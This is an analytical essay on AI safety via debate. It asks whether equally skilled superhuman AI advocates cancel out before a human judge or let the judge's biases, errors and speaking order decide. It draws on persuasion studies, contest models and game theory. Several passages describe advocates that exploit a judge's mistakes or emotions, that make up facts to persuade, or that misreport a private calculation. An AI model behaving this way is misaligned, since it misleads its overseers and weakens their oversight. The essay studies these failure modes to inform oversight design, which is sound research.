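# Whether equally superhuman opposing advocates cancel out or leave the decision to the judge's biases

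## The question and its setting: two AI advocates and a weaker judge

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a human or a weaker AI model hears both and picks a winner, and developers train the systems on the verdicts. Researchers at OpenAI published the idea in 2018, when no AI system could argue competently about a serious question. Today's systems can, which makes it urgent to know what the verdict would depend on if both systems argued equally well, and better than any human.

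Suppose a woman must decide whether doctors should treat her father's pneumonia with antibiotics. Ten years ago, while his mind was clear, he signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if he ever developed severe dementia. He now has severe dementia, has forgotten the document, and seems to enjoy his days. She puts the question to two copies of one AI model, each far more persuasive than any human. One copy argues for the antibiotics and the other against. Each copy is an *advocate*, an AI system or person that argues one side of a question and earns a reward if the judge decides for that side. The daughter is the *judge*, who hears both advocates and gives the verdict.

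One view is that she can rely on the debate because both copies have the same persuasive techniques, so neither gains an advantage from them. If the advocate for treatment plays on her guilt, its opponent can play on her guilt in the other direction or tell her what is going on. The copies differ in which side they argue, so if one wins, it should be because it had better reasons. On this view, extra persuasive power even helps her, since a stronger advocate will find considerations she would have missed and explain them in terms she can follow. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay asking psychologists and others to help test debate, contains a cautious version of this hope, which is that misleading the judge should remain a losing strategy when the sides are reasonably well matched.

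The opposing view is that evenly matched advocates can leave the decision to the judge's biases. Suppose the daughter has a horror of letting anyone die. If the two advocates sway her equally in opposite directions, she will still lean towards antibiotics, and the advocate for antibiotics will win whether or not it had the better case. Because the advocates' reward depends on her verdict, they will also fit every argument to whatever moves her. If she has no leaning, two superhuman advocates may build cases that look equally compelling to her, and she may side with whoever spoke last or with whichever thought was uppermost when she had to choose. The 2019 essay describes this danger too. It says debate "acts as an amplifier" that could strip a strong judge of biases and make a weak judge's biases worse, perhaps with a threshold of ability between the two outcomes. The essay presents the threshold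 as an intuition and leaves open which side of it people are on.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the game five rules:

1. Both advocates receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One advocate wins exactly when the other loses, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

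The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so the advocates gain nothing by cooperating against the judge. Irving and his co-authors considered but rejected rewarding both advocates for honesty, because two advocates with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. The judge's instructions can simply be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side thinks no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii partway through, she would have lost, since the switch concedes that Bali beat Alaska. The advocates therefore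 follow a single line of argument, the one on which each thinks its chances are best, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. The judge treats the outcome as evidence about the lines they did not follow. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score. After training, the developers can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer.

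In this original version, the advocates choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The daughter instead assigned her advocates opposite sides. The experiments in the 2018 paper similarly required one player to be honest and the other to lie.

None of the five rules ensures that the opponent is competent. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and then the judge is no better off than with Alice alone. Irving and colleagues wanted matched advocates for this reason, and they proposed to get them through *self-play*, a form of training in which one model argues both sides and learns from the verdicts. The model's opponent then improves as the model does. Programs such as AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way.

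*Equal skill* means that neither advocate would win more often than the other if someone assigned sides and speaking order at random. Two copies of one model meet this condition automatically, but their debates can still favor one side heavily. Suppose the case for antibiotics wins 80% of debates before this particular daughter, whichever copy argues it. Each copy then wins 80% of the time when arguing for antibiotics and 20% when arguing against them, which averages to 50% when sides are assigned at random. The 80% might reflect the strength of the reasons or the daughter's horror of letting people die, and the advocates' equal skill doesn't show which. A model may also be better at arguing one side than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports such a difference. Two copies would still count as equal because both would be weaker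 on the same side.

### One persuader or two

Let H represent the judge, with H = 1 when the judge accepts an answer to question *q*. A persuader with no opponent succeeds if there is some statement *x*, sound or misleading, for which H(*q*, *x*) = 1. If an opponent can make any reply *y*, the persuader needs a statement *x* such that H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*, which means *x* must survive even the best available objection. Both conditions depend on what the judge accepts, not on what is true. Surviving every objection is therefore a sign of being right only if the judge responds properly to objections, and the proposal depends on the claim that, for such a judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

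In Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast interview with Geoffrey Irving, the host Spencer Greenberg worried that debate would amount to optimising against the human brain, and that the winning move might be to make the listener feel like a bad person for disagreeing. Irving answered that this problem exists without debate, because developers already train models on human approval, and a model trained that way can learn any emotional trick that earns approval. His intuition was that, with the model's abilities held fixed, adding a second model to point out the tricks is an improvement. This is a good argument for using two advocates instead of one, but it doesn't show that their tricks cancel out.

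The comparison has some experimental support. In 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported a test in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19 with the help of either two opposed AI advisers or a single one, which argued for the right answer half of the time. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with the single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical judges who had started out wrong, so the benefit of a second adviser still depended heavily on what judges already believed.

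### How persuasive AI systems are

"Superhuman persuasion" has no agreed meaning. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, reserves the term for systems meaningfully better, in several important respects, than the best humans at their specialities, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy. Linch counts deception as part of the skill. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. The hopeful view of the daughter's case, that the manipulation will cancel out and the reasons will remain, needs something like Simon's distinction.

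The best measurement so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat. To give the humans a chance, they let the elite debaters, who included four world champions, choose the issues, gave them three weeks' notice, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered a top prize of £1,000.

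| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 50. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 points, compared with 6.6 for professional fundraisers. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later,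 the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's lead probably came from the number of factual claims it made, which bears directly on debate. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims.

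But each participant in these experiments talked to one persuader at a time, with no rival to point out false claims. The results therefore show that AI systems are highly persuasive when unopposed, but not whether a flood of dubious claims would still persuade people if an opponent could reply just as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss contests in which both sides can get the best systems. They suggest that influence could then pass to the companies that build the systems, since those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A model that argues only one side at full strength would make the contest unequal from the start.

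Direct contests between AI and skilled humans look less one-sided, at least with older models. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, met 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, with five raters for each. It won 51.2% of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls frontier models superhuman on paper but finds no matching evidence outside experiments, and Linch places them overall somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Advocates as strong as the daughter's are still an extrapolation, though a much smaller one than in 2018.

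### Bias, noise and order

*Judge bias* is a repeatable tendency to favour some conclusions or styles of argument for reasons unrelated to their merit. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Irving gave an example from early work at OpenAI on training models from human ratings. The raters took long answers and long words as signs of intelligence, so the model learned to use every word the limit allowed and to choose longer words. Much of its apparent quality disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

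*Noise* is variation in verdicts that has no stable direction and would differ if the same debate were run or judged again. The daughter might read the transcript on Monday and choose antibiotics, then reread it on Thursday after a bad night and choose against them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats a human judge as a source that returns answers with certain probabilities. Asking the judge often enough reveals the typical answer, but more asking does not help if that answer is wrong.

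An *order effect* is a change in an advocate's chance of winning caused only by when it speaks. Irving and colleagues found one in a game without language. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, six in total. One player tried to get the digit recognised and the other tried to prevent it. The honest player won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the gap shrank to three points, with the honest player winning 87.4% of games moving first and 90.4% moving second. With human judges, the corresponding worry is that the judge's opinion will swing with every new statement until the end. Irving and colleagues regard such swings as a sign that the debate is not working, and they suggest checking for them by asking the judge's opinion during the debate.

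So the daughter's verdict could depend on reasons, bias, speaking order or chance. Repeating the debate would expose chance, because the winner would keep changing. Reversing the speaking order would expose an order effect. Reasons and bias are harder to separate, because either one would keep favouring the same answer however often she repeats the debate and whichever copy argues for it. Someone who already knew the right answer could tell them apart, but nobody knows the right answer about her father.

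## What equal skill cancels and what it leaves

A small calculation can separate the part of a verdict that equal skill removes from the parts it leaves alone. The convenient scale for it is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of an advocate's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Unlike percentages, log-odds let one add up separate influences on a verdict:

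log-odds that A wins = reasons + (skill of A − skill of B) + bias + order + noise

A and B are the two advocates, and each term is positive when it helps A and negative when it helps B. The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these terms for a real judge, and real influences may not simply add together.

Equal skill sets the bracket to zero and leaves the other four terms unchanged. In the case of the daughter who must decide about her father's antibiotics, suppose for the arithmetic that the better reasons favour honouring the document he signed, and that A argues for that side. Suppose also that those reasons have a weight of +1 and her horror of letting anyone die has a weight of −1.5. With order and noise at zero, A's log-odds are −0.5, which is a 38% chance. That chance is the same for any two equally skilled advocates, whether they are nervous students or copies of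 a superhuman model.

Equal skill still helps her, because a gap in skill would change the outcome for reasons unrelated to her father. A would win 82% of the time if it had a lead in skill worth 2 on this scale, and 8% of the time if B had the same lead.

So each of the two views is partly right here. Skill does drop out, as the hopeful view holds, but the reasons don't then decide alone. The bias does survive, as the opposing view holds, but it was there before the debate and equal skill has not enlarged it. If she had decided by herself and never thought of the reasons A brought up, the document would have had an 18% chance. The debate raised that to 38%, which is still the wrong side of even. (If reasons and bias were both close to zero, noise would settle the matter, and chance plays a larger part as gaps in skill shrink.)

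The doubtful step in this arithmetic is the assumption that skill only adds. Skilled advocates may also change how heavily the judge weighs everything else:

| What skilled advocates do to the judge | Reasons | Bias | Sum | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both weights alone | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Double the weight of reasons | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Double the weight of bias | +1 | −3 | −2 | 12% |
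| Double both | +2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Halve the weight of bias | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 56% |

The answer depends on which weight grows faster as both advocates improve. With these starting values, A becomes the favourite once the advocates have multiplied the reasons by more than one and a half times as much as they have multiplied the bias. Doubling both hurts A's chances because the bias started out larger, though it would have helped if the reasons had. This is one way to understand the idea in the 2019 essay on debate and social science that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it.

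An advocate adds weight to reasons when it finds a consideration the daughter would have missed, or shows her exactly where the other side's argument fails. It adds weight to bias when it describes her father's last hours in a way that increases her horror. It can also reduce the weight of bias, for instance by pointing out that she would feel the same horror whatever he had signed. Here A wants to calm her horror and B wants to inflame it. Since they are equally skilled, the result depends on whether calming her is easier than frightening her, which the definition of equal skill doesn't settle.

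### Contest formulas from economics

Economists who study lawsuits, lobbying and advertising use a formula with the same property. If one side puts in effort *x* and the other puts in effort *y*, the first side wins with probability

p = b·x^r / (b·x^r + y^r)

The exponent *r* measures how decisive effort is, and *b* is a head start for the first side. The first side's odds of winning, p/(1 − p), are b·(x/y)^r. When the efforts are equal, (x/y)^r is 1 for any *r*, so p = b/(1 + b). With b = 2, the favoured side wins two thirds of the time, whether each side spends an hour on its case or a million hours. The exponent matters only when the efforts differ. If the favoured side puts in half as much effort as its opponent, its chance of winning falls to 50% when *r* is 1 and to 20% when *r* is 3.

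The logarithm of those odds is ln b + r(ln x − ln y). This is the additive model again, with effort in place of skill and *b* representing everything else. Whether the decision rests on the reasons when the advocates are equal therefore depends on what *b* contains.

In one well-known model of lawsuits, equal skill leaves only the truth to decide the outcome. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) made success depend on two main factors, the defendant's true degree of fault and each side's effort. They counted an outcome as just when the plaintiff's relative success equals the defendant's fault, so a defendant who is 70% to blame should lose 70% of what is at stake. They found that whether a court reaches that outcome depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. If both sides make equal effort, only fault is left to influence the court. The court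 might still react too strongly or too weakly to it, but the hopeful view of debate would be roughly correct.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, complained that earlier derivations of such formulas gave the audience no active part. They began with a court that starts from some prior probability of guilt, looks at the evidence from both sides, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

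odds of guilt = prior odds × k × (plaintiff's evidence ÷ defendant's evidence)^s

Here *k* is the court's bias in weighing the two sides' evidence, with values above 1 favouring the plaintiff, and *s* is the court's sensitivity to evidence. The court compares the two bodies of evidence as a ratio. Skaperdas and Vaidya defend this with experiments in which people's sense of brightness and loudness follows the same kind of power law. This matters because a judge who responds to ratios won't be affected if both sides make their cases ten times stronger.

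Truth comes in when each side gathers its evidence. For the same effort, the side with the truth finds more. Let *t* stand for the plaintiff's share of the evidence when both try equally hard, so that *t* is above one half when the defendant is guilty and below it when the defendant is innocent. With equal effort, the effort drops out of the formula:

odds of guilt = prior odds × k × (t ÷ (1 − t))^s

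Suppose the defendant is guilty and *t* is 0.7, which makes the plaintiff's evidence 2.33 times as strong as the defendant's. Suppose the court weighs the evidence fairly but starts with only a 20% belief in guilt, or odds of 0.25. With a sensitivity of 1, the odds rise to 0.58 and the court's belief in guilt rises to 37%. More effort on both sides leaves it at 37%. But if the court's sensitivity rises to 2, the evidence counts as 2.33 squared, which raises the odds to 1.36 and the belief to 58%. The advocates' extra skill therefore helps the side with the truth if it makes the judge better at telling strong evidence from weak, but changes nothing if it makes both cases more impressive in the same proportion.

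The word "bias" needs care here, because the prior odds and *k* have the same effect in the formula, and no one can tell from a verdict alone which of them produced it. A low prior may reflect prejudice or well-founded background knowledge that the judge ought to use. The daughter's reluctance to let her father die could come from horror unconnected to the merits or from a sound belief about the value of his present life, and equal advocates would leave either in place.

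Skaperdas and Vaidya considered two ways a court might turn its belief in a defendant's guilt into a verdict. If the court convicts with a probability equal to its belief, the plaintiff above wins 37% of the time. If it convicts whenever its belief passes a cut-off, a court with a cut-off of one half acquits this guilty defendant every time. Most judges probably work more like the second court, since a person who finds one side slightly more convincing doesn't leave the verdict to chance. A modest bias can therefore produce a completely one-sided record.

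The result changes if the advocates don't know the court's prior and regard every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The prior then cancels out, and with a cut-off of one half the plaintiff's chance of winning becomes *t*, or 70%. A large pool of judges whose leanings were spread evenly from one extreme to the other would give the same figure. Under a demanding standard of proof, with a cut-off of 90%, a plaintiff with the truth on its side wins only 21% of the time, but the legal system imposes that handicap on purpose. The daughter is a single judge, though, and her advocates could probably work out her leaning from a few sentences.

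#### When both sides can always find something

A second model by Skaperdas and Vaidya gives the pessimistic view its clearest mathematical basis. Each side finds either one convincing piece of evidence or nothing. More effort raises a side's chance of finding evidence, and having the truth on its side should raise it too. If both sides find evidence, or neither does, the court stays at its prior. If only one does, the court moves towards that side.

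Suppose a single unopposed piece is enough to carry the court across its cut-off. A court that starts just below the cut-off convicts only when the plaintiff has evidence and the defendant has none. A court that starts just above convicts unless the defendant alone has evidence. Now take a guilty defendant and two pairs of advocates, with invented success rates:

| Advocates | Plaintiff finds evidence | Defendant finds evidence | Conviction if the court starts just below the cut-off | Conviction if it starts just above |
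|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 20% | 48% | 92% |
| Superhuman | 98% | 95% | 5% | 98% |

With ordinary advocates, the truth has some effect on the verdict because a guilty defendant's side usually finds nothing convincing to present. With superhuman advocates, both sides nearly always find something convincing, so their evidence offsets and the court ends with the view it started with. A slight difference in that starting view now separates near-certain acquittal from near-certain conviction, even though nobody has become more biased. Truth used to give an advantage by making evidence easier to find, but that advantage has shrunk because finding evidence is no longer hard for either side.

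The model leaves out rebuttal. Skaperdas and Vaidya deliberately count as evidence anything that looks convincing to the court, and their court accepts it without considering who produced it or how hard they had to look. If the plaintiff's advocate could show that the defendant's evidence was worthless, the defendant's success rate would fall as the plaintiff's advocate improved. The prediction for AI debate would then depend on whether greater skill improves an advocate's ability to make a bad case look good more than an opponent's ability to show that it is bad. A judge who reasons about the advocates' motives would also change the prediction, but economists use different models for such judges.

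### People who hear both sides

Political scientists have tested whether opposing arguments cancel out for human listeners, using ordinary arguments written by people. They use the term *frame* for a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one consideration over others. For example, a limit on building around a city can be presented as a way to save green space or in terms of what it will cost. Many early experiments showed each participant one frame or none, then compared participants' opinions.

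According to adambrown.info's summary *Chong and Druckman*, Chong and Druckman (2007) argued in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* that this design exaggerates how much framing matters in the real world, where people usually meet the other side's frame as well. In their experiments, they asked adults and students about limits on urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some participants read one frame, and others read frames from both sides in various combinations.

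Chong and Druckman also separated strong frames from weak ones, using other people's ratings. On urban growth, the strong frames were preserving open space, in favour, and economic cost, against. The weak frames concerned building a sense of community and whether voters were competent to decide such things. Two opposing strong frames largely offset each other. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong side, and repeating the weak frame did little to change that.

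These experiments are good evidence that opposing frames can cancel, but weaker evidence that people then decide on the merits. A frame counted as strong if people found it persuasive, and an appeal to fear or prejudice could also be rated highly. Participants responded to how compelling an argument was, which doesn't show that they could tell whether it was sound. An advocate trained on verdicts would learn to produce frames that are strong in this sense.

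The same pattern appears in the wider literature. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Across all settings, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. In the more realistic experiments, where frames competed, the effects were small. Amsalem and Zoizner concluded that elites have only limited power to move people by framing issues, and that citizens seem more competent than some scholars suppose.

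The first conclusion follows more easily than the second. In a hypothetical experiment, people rate their support for a policy on a 100-point scale. Those who hear nothing average 50, those who hear only the case for it average 60, those who hear only the case against it average 40, and those who hear both average 50. The last group could average 50 because they compared the arguments and judged them about equal, because each argument pushed them ten points in opposite directions without their comparing anything, or because they stopped listening once they noticed that the two sides disagreed.

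We could tell these listeners apart by replacing one of the arguments with a bad one that is just as vivid and moving. Listeners who compare arguments should shift towards the side with the good argument, while those who respond only to persuasive force should stay at 50. Comparing strong frames with weak ones can't distinguish the two kinds of listener, because persuasive force and argument quality may change together.

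The starting point matters as well. Suppose people who hear neither frame average 70 instead of 50. Two equal opposing frames will then bring them back to 70. Competition stops one side from sweeping them along, but it leaves them with whatever they thought before. This looks like competence if they started with a sensible opinion, but they would also keep a prejudice, such as the daughter's horror of letting anyone die. A meta-analysis would show the same small net effect of framing in either case.

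An average can also hide a split. If half of a group is at 80 and half is at 20, the average is 50, although nobody is undecided. Public opinion researchers can reasonably focus on the average, but a debate usually has one judge and must produce one winner, so it matters which half the judge belongs to. All of this also assumes that listeners receive both messages together, because a gap in time between them can favour one side.

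### One model can be unequal on its two sides

The additive model treated each advocate's skill as a single number. A large experiment with chatbots gives a reason to doubt this. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for one candidate or the other in national elections. In the American part, they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or one arguing for Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Both chatbots were told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the participant's views.

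Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after a chatbot conversation of about six minutes. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives the same figures. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the smaller shift at more than two points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives shifts of almost four and about 2.3 points, but attributes the larger one to the pro-Trump chatbot. All four accounts describe the same set-up having unequal effects when the chatbot's side was reversed.

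Several things could have caused the gap. One candidate may have had the better case. Trump voters may have been easier to move than Harris voters, for example because they had heard less of the other side's argument. Or the model may have been better at arguing for Harris. The design can't separate these explanations, because the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots had to win over different people.

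Some evidence suggests that the model had unequal material. In all three countries studied (the US, Canada and Poland), the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones. David Rand, a senior author, suggested to 404 Media that the models had learned this from internet text, in which inaccurate claims lean to the right. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe this as persuasion exploiting imbalances in what the models know. The inaccuracy didn't necessarily make the pro-Trump chatbot less persuasive, because listeners are poor at spotting false claims, as was also the case in the later contest between AI and human debaters. But an opponent might spot them, so the same imbalance could hurt one side much more in a debate.

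In the additive model, an imbalance like this adds another term tied to the side being argued, so swapping the two copies doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge has no bias and the reasons favour A by 1, but the model is worse at arguing A's side by 1.5. A wins 38% of the time, the same as when the daughter was the judge. An observer who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell whether the judge or the model was at fault.

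The chatbots also had much more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on people who already agreed. This could mean that equal advocates would pull a biased judge towards the middle, because the one arguing against the judge's leaning would have more effect, but it could equally be a product of the scale. If a judge gives one side a 90% chance of being right, a shift of 1 in log-odds against that side lowers the figure by 13 points, to 77%. The same shift in its favour raises the figure by only 6 points, to 96%, because there is little room left below 100%. Together, the two shifts leave the judge at exactly 90%. An attitude rating isn't a probability, so the comparison is loose, but unequal shifts in points are compatible with complete cancellation.

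Prior exposure seems to matter too. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, far more than in the United States, where, according to Science News, they seldom changed anyone's planned vote. Rand attributed the difference to Americans already knowing both candidates well, because people respond less to new evidence the more they have already heard. If this carries over to debates, two strong advocates may leave a judge close to where she started on a familiar question, but their arguments should count for more on an unfamiliar one.

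### What grows with skill

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a companion study in *Science*, bears on which influence grows as persuaders improve. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai report that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Extra training mattered more, and training models specifically to persuade made them up to 50% more effective. A version that combined every technique moved people by 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26 points.

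The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by almost 11 points, compared with about 8.3 when a model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the models less accurate. Science News reports that the share of accurate claims from OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from roughly 80% to 60%. Rand said that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts to make things up. He did not think false claims were more persuasive than true ones.

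That could help the better-supported side or hurt it. The side with more truth behind it has more accurate facts to use, so up to a point the number of facts is a rough guide to merit, and listeners can reasonably respond to it. Past that point, both sides can keep producing claims without limit, so their totals even out and a judge can no longer use the count as a guide. This is the situation in which both sides always find convincing evidence. However, the *Science* experiments included no opponent, and a made-up fact is an obvious thing for an opponent to challenge.

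### Equal ability in an unequal contest

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, did not expect self-play to make the two sides equal. In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, he listed the use of one model on both sides as a possible advantage over human debate, where a smoother or cleverer speaker may beat an honest one. But he didn't consider it a large advantage, because in practice the model "will have asymmetric abilities for the different sides of an argument". The chatbot study is consistent with his expectation but can't confirm it.

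Other contributors to the discussion described ways equally able advocates could still face unequal tasks, such as when one has private knowledge. If two suppliers compete for a contract and one lies about how it makes its product, the other may have no way to refute the lie. Two copies of a model start with the same information, but one might run a long calculation before the debate and misreport the result, which the other couldn't check in the time available. Christiano suggested that developers might let each copy see some of the other's internal activity, which human debaters can't do, so that it would know of any subtle flaw its opponent had planted.

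The rules can also favour one kind of answer. Short debates favour answers that need only short arguments. One contributor gave the example of software, where a program's speed is easy to point to but the merits of its overall design may take pages to explain, so advocates would promote fast programs over well-designed ones. Irving replied that one could also call this a bias towards answers people can be confident of, and that it was too early to say which description was more accurate. He wanted to know whether such debates would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know".

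Answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are also easier to attack. Even an honest and well-calibrated advocate will overestimate some of its points and underestimate others, and its opponent can ignore the underestimates and attack the worst overestimate. In the daughter's case, the argument for antibiotics might rest on dozens of small signs that her father enjoys his days, such as how he eats, whom he smiles at and whether he hums along to the radio. The argument against might rest on one signed page. An opponent could spend the whole debate on the least convincing sign, while the signed page offers far fewer places to attack. Christiano was fairly optimistic that better rules could fix this. Without them, the advocate with the signed page has an easier job than an equally skilled opponent, however strong or weak a reason the page is.

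## How a judge's errors decide a debate between perfect players

The contest formulas treat skill as a matter of degree. Perfect play is the limiting case, in which both advocates always make their best move. Perfect players of tic-tac-toe will always draw unless the rules change. In any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, including debate, every pair of best strategies leads to the same average result, which game theorists call the *value of the game*. For a debate, the question, the rules and the judge fix this value before anyone speaks.

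The judge is on that list because it determines what wins. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled debate mathematically and recommended treating the judge as one of the game's settings instead of as a player. The judge is H in the earlier condition for surviving every objection, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*, so a different H can produce a different winner. Suppose one daughter believes a signed refusal binds the person who signed it, and another believes nobody can bind their later self. The same two advocates, arguing the same case perfectly under the same rules, might get opposite verdicts from them.

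### The PSPACE theorem

The main theoretical argument for debate is that a limited judge can settle very hard questions if the players are good enough. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, such a judge can answer the class of questions called P. With one advocate giving it something to check, it can also handle NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to verify once found. Each further turn of argument and reply extends the range of questions it can settle. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

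For example, suppose Alice says there are 25 primes up to 100, with 15 of them up to 50 and 10 above. If she is lying about the total, she must be lying about at least one of the halves, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob picks again, and after at most seven rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and decide whether that number is prime. The same method would work for a range too long for anyone to count. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count, since Bob then has no way to win.

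Now suppose the judge makes one mistake and thinks 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice can claim 26 primes and give true counts for every range that doesn't include 91. Bob can then only trace the extra prime to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. If she instead gives the true total of 25, Bob can challenge each range that contains 91 until only that number is left, and the judge sides with Bob. The false answer therefore beats the true one, although the judge is right about 99 numbers out of 100. Testing this judge on a random number would reveal the error only 1% of the time, but perfect players steer the debate to that number.

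The theorem doesn't cover a judge who came with the problem, as the daughter did, so this case doesn't contradict it. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, *we can choose* a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. That judge is built for the problem and makes no mistakes in its part of the work, and the players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical matter.

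### Errors that perfect players look for

A smaller game shows how few errors a judge has to make for the honest side to lose. The honest advocate can open with any of three arguments, and its opponent has three replies. Before a sound judge, two of the openings beat every reply and the third loses to every reply, so the honest advocate can always win. The table shows the same game before a judge who wrongly accepts one reply to each of the two winning openings.

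| Honest side's opening | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Result against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (good) | Win | Win | Loss (judge's error) | Loss |
| Second (good) | Loss (judge's error) | Win | Win | Loss |
| Third (bad) | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |

If both sides pick at random, the honest side wins four of the nine combinations. A test of this judge on all nine exchanges would find seven correct verdicts. But with perfect play the honest side never wins, because the opponent always knows which reply will work.

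If the judge stops making one of the two errors, random play improves only slightly for the honest side, from four wins in nine to five. Perfect play goes from certain defeat to certain victory, since the honest side can now open with the argument that the judge handles correctly. So before a judge with one error, better advocates help the truth, and before a judge with two errors they ruin it. The 2019 essay on debate and social science guessed at a threshold of this kind. (If the judge's verdicts vary from one hearing to the next, each cell holds a chance of winning instead of a win or a loss, and perfect players choose their moves by those chances.)

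Spare lines of argument protect the truth here, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the honest side has *n* good openings, the opponent has *m* replies to each, and the judge wrongly accepts any given reply with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that every good opening fails is

(1 − (1 − e)^m)^n

If the judge has a 1% chance of error on each reply and the opponent has 100 possible replies, a single good opening fails 63% of the time, but ten good openings all fail only 1% of the time. If the opponent can think of 1,000 replies, all ten fail almost every time, and the honest side would need about 16,000 good openings to have an even chance. Superhuman skill gives the honest side more openings and its opponent more replies, but in this simple model the replies matter far more. Letting the honest side answer them would help it a lot.

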